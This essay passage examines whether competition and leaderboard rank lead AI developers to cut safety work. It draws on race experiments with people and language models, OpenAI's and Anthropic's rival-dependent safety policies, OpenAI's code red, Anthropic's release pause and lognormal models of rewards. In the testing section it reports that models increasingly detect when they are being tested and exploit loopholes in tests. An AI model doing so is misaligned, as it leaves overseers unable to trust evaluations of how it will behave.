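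The losing paper received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, so the full penalty is larger than the loss on one paper, though still far from winner-take-all.

Most of the citation penalty came from where the papers appeared, and the difference among papers in the same journal was only 4%. Reputation could also outweigh rank, since a little-known laboratory that beat a prominent one received only 46% of the citations.

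In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents thought the race was much harsher than it was. They expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, and they put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, compared with 3% in the data.

Such a mistake reduces safety spending in the worked example of two developers dividing a budget. When decisiveness is 4 and the second prize is 21% smaller than the first, each developer spends 86% of its budget on safety. If both believe the second prize is 59% smaller, each spends only 61%. AI developers could likewise race because they believe in a first-place premium that does not appear in sales data.

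### A race game for people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

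The player who is further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner then risks losing everything, including the prize. This risk is the share of moves on which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser faces no risk, even if it chose unsafe development on every move.

The table shows a player's expected payoff in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, calculated from these rules.

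| Player's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Eight safe, one unsafe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A half-step lead wins the whole prize, so one unsafe move has a high payoff even at the highest risk level. Although a real opponent may respond with an unsafe move, and nobody knows which round will be the last, the temptation to be slightly less safe than the rival hardly depends on the maximum risk.

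That may help explain why the planned tests found no effect. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

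*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared these players with seven language models playing the same game. People chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Play varied widely from person to person, while most of the models each stuck to a few patterns.

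The models' choices are hard to interpret and provide little evidence about how companies behave. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. Instructions about a player's personality also strongly affected the choices. Without them, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind in races with three to five players. When the instructions described a risk-seeking company executive, it took more risks when it was ahead.

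Neither experiment tests whether players would act more safely if second place earned nearly as much as first, which is the comparison most important to the leaderboard argument. First place always takes the whole prize. Researchers could test this by giving the winner all 100 points in some races and splitting them 55 to 45 in others. The game also has no shared catastrophe, since an unsafe move slightly lowers the opponent's payoff for that round and can make the opponent lose the prize, but never puts the opponent at risk of losing everything. A real company in second place can still suffer when its own model fails.

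### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written their rivals' behaviour into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first:

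- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a careless release by a rival raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

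The last condition prevents some races to the bottom. Two companies that both followed the rule could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But if a third company had almost no safeguards, both could reduce theirs to just above its level, provided they judged the added risk to be small. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements but does not show that it has done so.

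Anthropic changed its policy more substantially. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections.

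Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

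The July version makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The last row of the table covers a case they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if needed |
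| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

The last case is the most dangerous one in race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Anthropic's commitments follow a similar pattern. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and since April it has said explicitly that it remains free to do so.

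These documents are the most direct evidence that rivalry affects what developers promise. They are weaker evidence about what developers do, since a company can drop a promise and remain as careful as before. OpenAI's clause depends on a competitor's safeguards, and Anthropic worries about losing its influence over how the most powerful AI develops, so neither describes a rivalry over rank.

### Testing at a faster pace

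Shorter or weaker testing would be better evidence of a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, the company has built a growing set of automated tests, while continuing slower expert-led studies. The number of days a company spends on testing doesn't show whether automation finds the same dangers in less time or misses some that experts would have caught.

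Less frequent testing can also have reasons other than carelessness. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between its main evaluations from three months to six because it found that the shorter schedule forced teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Anthropic (2026) also lists shortcomings from the policy's first year, including one set of evaluations that finished three days late and some evaluations that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk.

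Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company that spends as long on testing as it did two years ago could therefore learn less about how its model will behave after release.

### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI's code red of December 2025 is a clear example of a company changing its priorities in response to a rival. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Sam Altman had sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to Invezz (2025), the memo set up daily calls among the responsible teams and encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily.

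Google had launched Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it became the first model to score above 1,500 on the Arena leaderboard. Search Engine Journal linked the memo to Gemini's results on benchmarks and third-party leaderboards. Goldman (2025) described a wider contest that also included Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to worry as well. PPC Land reported that Gemini's monthly users grew from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out. OpenAI also declared a less urgent "code orange" over ChatGPT before the code red. The memo's priorities were personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could answer, all of which users notice. Concern about losing customers therefore seems to explain the code red better than concern about losing a rank, although improvements that please users would also tend to win votes on Arena.

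OpenAI reportedly delayed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. None of these is safety work, and delaying the agents may have reduced some risks. Staff could still have moved away from safety, or hurried the tests for the next model, which Altman said would come out the following week. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described the code red as a way to speed up improvement in particular areas (Fortune, 2025). The episode shows that competition can quickly redirect a developer's staff, but the resources known to have moved came from other products.

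Delaying advertising also delayed revenue, so if investors prompted the code red, they presumably cared more about ChatGPT's future position than its immediate income.

### Models that companies held back

Developers have also accepted delays and restrictions despite the competition. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks that year, and six later signed the White House Accord. Such promises are easy to make, but extra safeguards can drive customers away by blocking harmless requests.

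Some safety work has also gone faster than planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company set that goal in February, the same month it dropped its commitment to pause.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, a striking counterexample to the claim that rivalry reduces care. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing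 to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

Anthropic had one of the top two models at the time, and OpenAI's was close behind. Public leaderboards mostly rank models that people can use, so when Anthropic stopped releasing models, it accepted the risk of losing first place and some customers. It did so only eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors were watching closely. If leaderboard rank had been its main concern, it would probably have kept releasing models.

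The pause is weaker evidence against a race to build far more powerful AI. A company can stop releasing models to the public while still training new ones and using them in its own research. The decision is also very recent, and a leading company can wait more easily than one trying to catch up.

### Which kind of rivalry

The next table gives the most likely source of pressure in each case, judged from the companies' stated reasons and the timing of events.

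| Case | What changed | Most likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | OpenAI may relax safeguards under strict conditions | A careless release by another developer |
| OpenAI's code red, 2025 | Staff and attention moved to ChatGPT | Customers, perhaps reinforced by leaderboard results |
| Anthropic's policy revision, 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | Fear of falling behind as AI becomes more powerful |
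| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | Anthropic held back new models | None toward speed; it acted against pressure from customers and leaderboards |

Investors could be the cause of any of the first three, since they pay both for growth in customers and for a chance to build far more powerful AI first. A company's stated reasons can also mislead, because it would rather blame careless rivals for a weaker commitment than admit that it wants to be first.

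None of these cases shows a developer cutting safety work to gain a place on a leaderboard. The Llama 4 episode shows that developers will tune a model for a ranking, but it doesn't show that Meta took resources from safety to do so.

### What would show that rank itself matters

To test the leaderboard argument, researchers would need regular records from several developers, including the staff hours and computing power devoted to safety, the tests planned and completed before each release, and the serious faults discovered afterwards. Researchers would then compare these records with the developers' ranks, allowing for changes in capability, sales and funding.

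The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety could mislead on its own. If that share falls from 5% to 4% while the total doubles, safety work receives 60% more computing power, although the lower share would still show that capability research was growing faster. Staff resignations would also be hard to interpret, because people may leave over a worsening safety culture, a disagreement about strategy or a better offer elsewhere. Exit interviews and records of which safety projects lost people would help separate these reasons.

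The best cases would be changes in a developer's rank that were unrelated to its models, such as when Epoch AI's recalculation swapped the top two models for June 2026. Suppose a similar correction moved a developer from first place to second, and the developer then cut the testing time for its next model from 30 days to 24. If developers whose ranks had not changed cut theirs from 30 days to 28 over the same period, the change in rank would account for about four days. Researchers would still need to check whether the developer had dropped important tests or run them faster.

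One such case could easily be a coincidence, and there are only a few frontier developers. A leaderboard could produce more evidence by putting models with practically equal scores in a shared tier, instead of giving each its own rank, in randomly chosen months. If developers did more safety testing in those months, and their sales and capability trends had not changed, the ranks would be the likely cause of the difference. Developers plan releases months ahead, so the leaderboard would have to announce each period well in advance and keep it going long enough to affect their decisions.

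## Where the lognormal comparison holds and where it fails

Outcomes in fields such as scientific research often follow a lognormal distribution. If AI developers' outcomes do too, a slightly better developer could earn far more than its closest rival. That would support the leaderboard argument's claim that rewards are steep, but it would not show that developers neglect safety.

### Factors that multiply

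In 1957, the physicist William Shockley, who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, published an explanation of why research output is so unequal. According to *The fair reward problem* (2019), he found that the most productive people in research laboratories could produce a hundred times as much as the least productive, and that the logarithm of researchers' publication rates was normally distributed. To explain this, he proposed that research depends on several abilities that multiply together.

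In *Leaky Pipelines*, Gwern describes this as a series of stages. A scientist has an idea, tests it, writes up the result and gets it published, and each stage can only use what the previous one delivered. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight stages produces 1.5⁸, or nearly 26 times as much.

The lognormal distribution follows from taking logarithms. If output is the product of *k* factors,

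output = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

then its logarithm is a sum:

log(output) = log(f₁) + log(f₂) + … + log(f_k)

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal as long as none of them dominates. The logarithm of output is then approximately normal, so output is approximately lognormal. If the logarithm of each of the *k* factors has standard deviation *s*, the logarithm of output has standard deviation σ = *s*√*k*.

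With eight factors and σ = 1, *s* is about 0.35. Being one standard deviation above average at a single factor raises output by 42%, while being that far above average at all eight multiplies it by 17. If the abilities are independent, about one person in 430 produces at least that much.

Growth can have the same effect. Downey, in *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, simulated people whose weight grew by a random percentage each year for 40 years. Each person's final weight was their starting weight multiplied by 40 growth factors, so the final weights followed a lognormal distribution. Downey suggests that skills may grow this way too, because people who know more learn faster.

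### How far first place is ahead of second

Suppose *n* developers' outcomes are independent draws from the same lognormal distribution. The typical ratio of first place to second is

ratio = e^(σ × (*m*₁ − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average highest and second-highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for calculating them. With five developers, *m*₁ is 1.163 and *m*₂ is 0.495. If σ is 1, the ratio is e^0.668, or about 1.95. "Typical" here means that the logarithms of the ratio are averaged before converting back, which stops a few huge leads from dominating the result.

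The Pareto distribution has a heavier upper tail. The chance that an outcome exceeds *x* is

P(outcome > *x*) = (minimum / *x*)^*a*

and a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. The logarithm of a Pareto outcome follows an exponential distribution, for which the average gap between the top two draws is 1/*a* however many draws there are. The typical ratio of first to second is therefore e^(1/*a*).

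| Entrants | Lognormal, σ = 0.1 | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Pareto, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.43 | 1.95 |

In the lognormal columns, the ratio between first and second shrinks as entrants are added, because more of them finish close behind the leader. The dollar gap can still grow, because the best of 100 is much better than the best of five. If the median outcome is $1 billion and σ is 1, the typical gap rises from about $1.6 billion with five entrants to $3.7 billion with 100. Effort in a tournament depends on the dollar gap, so a smaller ratio does not necessarily mean a weaker incentive.

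The first two columns also show that lognormally distributed outcomes can be almost equal. In Epoch AI's comparison of US pay by occupation, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, while the figure for truck drivers is 1.4. If pay in both jobs is lognormal, σ is about 1.1 for actors and 0.26 for truck drivers. Among five actors chosen at random, the best paid would typically earn 2.1 times as much as the next, compared with 1.2 times among five truck drivers. To show that first place is worth much more than second for AI developers, someone would therefore have to measure σ as well as show that their outcomes are lognormal.

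### Which distribution fits

Studies of scientists' productivity disagree about the shape of the distribution at the very top, which determines how far ahead first place is. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that a lognormal described productivity much better than a power law, which is the shape of a Pareto distribution's tail. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline* (2009) used a lognormal for most authors in six journals but a power law for the most productive. It also noted that multiplied factors can produce either shape, depending on the conditions.

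*On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compared lognormal and power-law fits in five groups: German fighter pilots in the Second World War, American biologists and computer scientists competing for grants, American Olympic swimmers, and French Olympic fencers. In all five, the lognormal fitted the upper tail best and the power law failed the paper's test. For the fencers and computer scientists, a distribution with an even thinner tail also passed.

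Power laws did appear in a few shorter periods when a small group was dominant. One appeared among pilots who scored their first victory in 1940, when highly trained Germans faced less prepared opponents. By analogy, a developer whose lead kept growing might produce a Pareto-like gap at the top. But with only a handful of frontier developers, there would be too little data to tell a Pareto distribution from a lognormal one.

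### Long tasks

The comparison works best for tasks with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *q*, and mistakes are independent, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *q*^*n*. The table compares two models whose reliability differs by half a percentage point per step.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step |
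|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The benefit to a buyer can grow even faster. Suppose a finished 100-step task is worth $100 and a failed one costs $50 to clean up. The model with the higher error rate is then worth about $5 per attempt, and the one with half that rate is worth about $41, eight times as much.

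That advantage depends on task length. The models are nearly equal on a ten-step task, and both are useless on a 1,000-step task. The advantage also shrinks if models can recover from mistakes. If each model notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, the success rates on the 100-step task rise to 90% and 95%, and an attempt is worth $86 and $93, respectively. Long tasks therefore support the claim about steep rewards mainly where errors are hard to detect or undo.

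Rank-based payoffs don't imply that developers will neglect safety. A developer that reduces mistakes on long tasks may also prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The danger is greater when the model also gets better at completing harmful tasks, and buyers have little reason to pay a developer to prevent that.

### Leads that speed up research

A lead could also compound if developers use their best models to build the next ones and the leader's better model lets it improve at a faster percentage rate. If developer A is 5% ahead of B and both improve by 50% a year, A stays 5% ahead. But if A improves by 60% a year while B improves by 50%, A is 45% ahead after five years.

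Luck alone spreads developers out more slowly than a lasting advantage in growth rate does. Suppose each developer's growth varies independently from year to year, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. The spread between developers, σ, would be 0.6 after four years and 0.9 after nine, because good and bad years partly cancel. The lead from a lasting advantage grows in proportion to time.

How strong this effect could be depends on how much better the leader's research is, and high pay is poor evidence of that. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold difference in researchers' pay reflected a hundredfold difference in quality, an AI that simulated a top researcher might speed up progress much more than one that simulated an average researcher. If the pay gap reflects the size of the market instead, the difference in quality could be small. Likewise, a developer can earn twice as much as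 its rival without being able to do research twice as fast.

If leads compound, being slightly ahead could be very valuable, and a developer would have a strong reason not to pause for safety work. This is the best argument for applying the comparison to both claims. But developers would have that reason even without public rankings, as they would with any large future prize.

### Shrinking returns to computing power

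Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that leads will shrink rather than compound. They start from a formula for a language model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however large *C* becomes. Doubling *C* reduces the part of the loss above 1.7 by only about 10%.

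Gundlach and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit as chips and algorithms improve. The leader's advantage in loss grows for about three years, then shrinks. By their formulas, the leader would be spending about $340 million on a model after ten years, yet its advantage would be less than half its peak. With an older estimate of how loss falls with computing power, the advantage peaks after about ten years instead.

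They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, because a small difference in loss could still matter a great deal to users. The gap again widens and then closes. For tasks that require several correct answers in a row, they raise the score to the power of the number of answers, as in the reliability table above. Longer tasks prolong the leader's advantage but lower its peak, partly because no model in the data scored above 80%, which limits success on a five-answer task to 33%.

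The real-world evidence is mixed. In data from 2025, models priced at $0.50–1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough measure of training compute, instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

They also name two exceptions to their argument. First, the formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. It may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or for training on model-generated text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on such methods. Second, small differences can decide contests between opponents, as in a sprint, so the leader's advantage may last longer in such contests.

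Shrinking returns weaken the claim about steep rewards, because a developer has to spend far more for each further gain and rivals can follow cheaply. A smaller advantage also gives developers less reason to rush, which could improve safety. But cheap models could give many more people dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons. A careful developer with a large lead also has time to do safety research before such capabilities spread, and it loses that time as others catch up.

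### A spread of outcomes is not a set of prizes

A lognormal distribution describes how outcomes are spread, but not how payoffs depend on rank. Five independent writers whose incomes are lognormal with σ = 1 might earn $320,000, $164,000, $100,000, $61,000 and $31,000. These incomes resemble tournament prizes because the largest gap is at the top. But if the second writer sells more books to new readers, the first writer's income need not fall.

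Zhukov and colleagues' data show that rivalry can also produce a lognormal distribution. An Olympic final has one gold medal, so a swimmer who wins it keeps everyone else in the race from winning it. Scientists compete much less for a fixed supply of publications, yet both swimmers' medals and scientists' publications can be approximately lognormal. We therefore can't infer from the shape of the distribution how much of one entrant's success comes at the expense of others.

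This weakens both claims. Unequal incomes do not show that a higher rank brings a prize, and without evidence of business stealing, there is one less reason to expect too little safety work. Supporters of the leaderboard argument can reply that developers could still neglect safety if their pay rises steeply with their own capability, or if the harm falls on outsiders. This is a good defense of the claim about safety, but neither effect depends on rank.

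### Ratings, ceilings and the choice of zero

Arena's ratings are on a logarithmic scale, with a model's strength proportional to 10^(rating/400). A 10-point lead means 6% more strength anywhere on the scale, and a lead of about 120 points means twice the strength. If ratings are normally distributed, strength is lognormal.

By this measure the top models are close together. The 56-point lead of first place over 20th makes the leader about 1.4 times as strong. If the strengths of 100 models were lognormal with σ = 1, first place would typically be about five times as strong as 20th.

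Ratings can't be compared as ratios because their zero point is arbitrary, so a model rated 1,500 is not 1.5 times as good as one rated 1,000. Downey found that a lognormal fitted the chess ratings of almost six million players poorly when the bottom of the scale was 100, but fitted the same ratings well after he moved it to 550. Assuming that ratings should be lognormal can exaggerate or hide the difference between models.

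A lognormal has no upper limit, but scores on fixed tests stop at 100%, so the top scores bunch together as models improve.

These points weaken the claim about steep rewards but have little effect on the one about safety. The main objection to them is that scores can understate the value of a lead. A rise from 96% to 98% adds only two points but halves the errors, which could double the length of task a model can finish. Arena's users also tend to judge individual answers, so their votes may not reflect differences that appear only in long projects. But if the rewards come from long projects, developers should care more about performance on them than about Arena rank.

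### Few developers, learning from one another

The calculation for first and second place assumed independent draws. AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Anything that improves all their models by the same percentage cancels out of the ratio between them. If a share ρ of the variation in their log outcomes is common to all of them, the ratio becomes

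ratio = e^(σ × √(1 − ρ) × (*m*₁ − *m*₂))

With five developers and σ = 1, the ratio falls from 1.95 to 1.40 when three-quarters of the variation is shared, and to 1.24 when nine-tenths is. The ratio would fall further if developers that are behind copied those ahead.

Customer numbers do not follow the pattern for independent draws either. Among five independent lognormal outcomes with σ = 1, the largest is typically 1.95 times the second, and the second is 1.64 times the third. In Ramp's October 2026 data, Anthropic had 1.1 times as many business customers as OpenAI, which had 6.4 times as many as SpaceXAI. One set of companies can't rule out a lognormal, but it does show how poorly a general distribution can predict the gaps among a few particular firms.

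The claim that rewards are steep is weaker when developers are similar, unless all buyers switch to whichever model is slightly better. A model 1% better than its rival could then win the sale, but sales data suggest that buyers are less responsive than that.

Similarity between developers can make safety worse. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, a leader whose rivals' capabilities are public takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. Copying could therefore reduce the reward for being ahead today while increasing the incentive to neglect safety in a race for a large future prize. Which effect is larger depends on whether that prize exists and how decisive a small lead would be.

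### Short leads

Lognormal totals, such as a scientist's lifetime output, often build up over years, while a place on a leaderboard may last only weeks. If first place brought in an extra $10 billion a year, holding it for seven weeks would be worth about $1.3 billion. A developer that spent $2 billion to get there would lose money unless it gained something lasting, such as customers who stayed after it lost the lead.

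Such customers are the best reason to think a short lead could still pay well. If a developer kept an extra $1 billion a year of business for three years after its seven weeks in first place, the lead would be worth $4.3 billion instead of $1.3 billion. The earlier evidence on early users makes this plausible, but it does not show that their loyalty depends on rank.

Short leads do less to weaken the claim that rankings push developers to neglect safety. A two-week delay for testing costs two weeks of extra income whether the lead would have lasted seven weeks or a year. If a rival is about to release a better model, a longer delay could mean the developer never reaches first place. A developer might therefore decide that the top rank is not worth a huge research budget and still hurry to release a model it has already built.

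### Price, products and safety as factors

The derivation of the lognormal also limits how much capability alone can matter, because it assumes many factors, none of them dominant. For a developer, these might include capability, price, reliability, customer support, access to business customers and the software built around the model. If eight such factors contributed equally and σ were 1, a developer one standard deviation better at capability alone would earn only 42% more. If capability dominated, income might still be lognormal, but this derivation would not explain why.

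When factors are multiplied, one low score also pulls down the whole product. In Downey's example, a runner who scores 0.9 on each of two factors has a product of 0.81, while a runner who scores 0.9 and 0.3 has only 0.27. By the same logic, a highly capable but unreliable model could lose to a balanced one.

A simple formula shows what this means for safety. Suppose a developer spends a share *x* of its budget on capability and the rest on safety, and its income is proportional to

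*x*^*α* × (1 − *x*)^*β*

where *α* and *β* are how strongly income depends on each. It earns the most when it spends *β*/(*α* + *β*) of its budget on safety. If *α* is 4 and *β* is 1, that is 20%. If *α* doubles to 8 and *β* to 2, income becomes far more sensitive to both, but the developer still spends 20% on safety. It neglects safety only if income depends too little on safety compared with the good that safety does.

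This weakens both claims, because it reduces the reward for capability alone and shows that steep rewards don't necessarily reduce spending on safety. A supporter of the leaderboard argument could reply that rankings raise *α* alone, as in the earlier example of work that is easy to measure. If *α* rose from 4 to 9 while *β* stayed at 1, safety's share would fall from 20% to 10%.

### Losses that a lognormal leaves out

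A lognormal outcome is always positive, so the worst case is an income close to zero. That fairly describes a failed book or research project, but a lognormal distribution cannot represent a catastrophe that mostly harms people outside the company.

Suppose a release's profit is lognormal, with a median of $10 billion and σ = 1. Its average profit is $16.5 billion because a few large successes pull up the average. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the release earns nothing and causes a $2 trillion catastrophe, which destroys the developer's existing $500 billion business and does $1.5 trillion of harm to others. The developer still gains about $6 billion on average, so it goes ahead, but with the harm to others included, the release loses about $24 billion on average.

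This point means that the lognormal comparison cannot support the claim about neglected safety, because it leaves out the harm that makes neglect so serious. The claim about steep rewards is unaffected. Someone could extend the comparison by giving damage its own lognormal distribution, since the size of a disaster may also depend on many factors that multiply. The extended version could show that developers take too much risk, but only because it adds the hazard externality.
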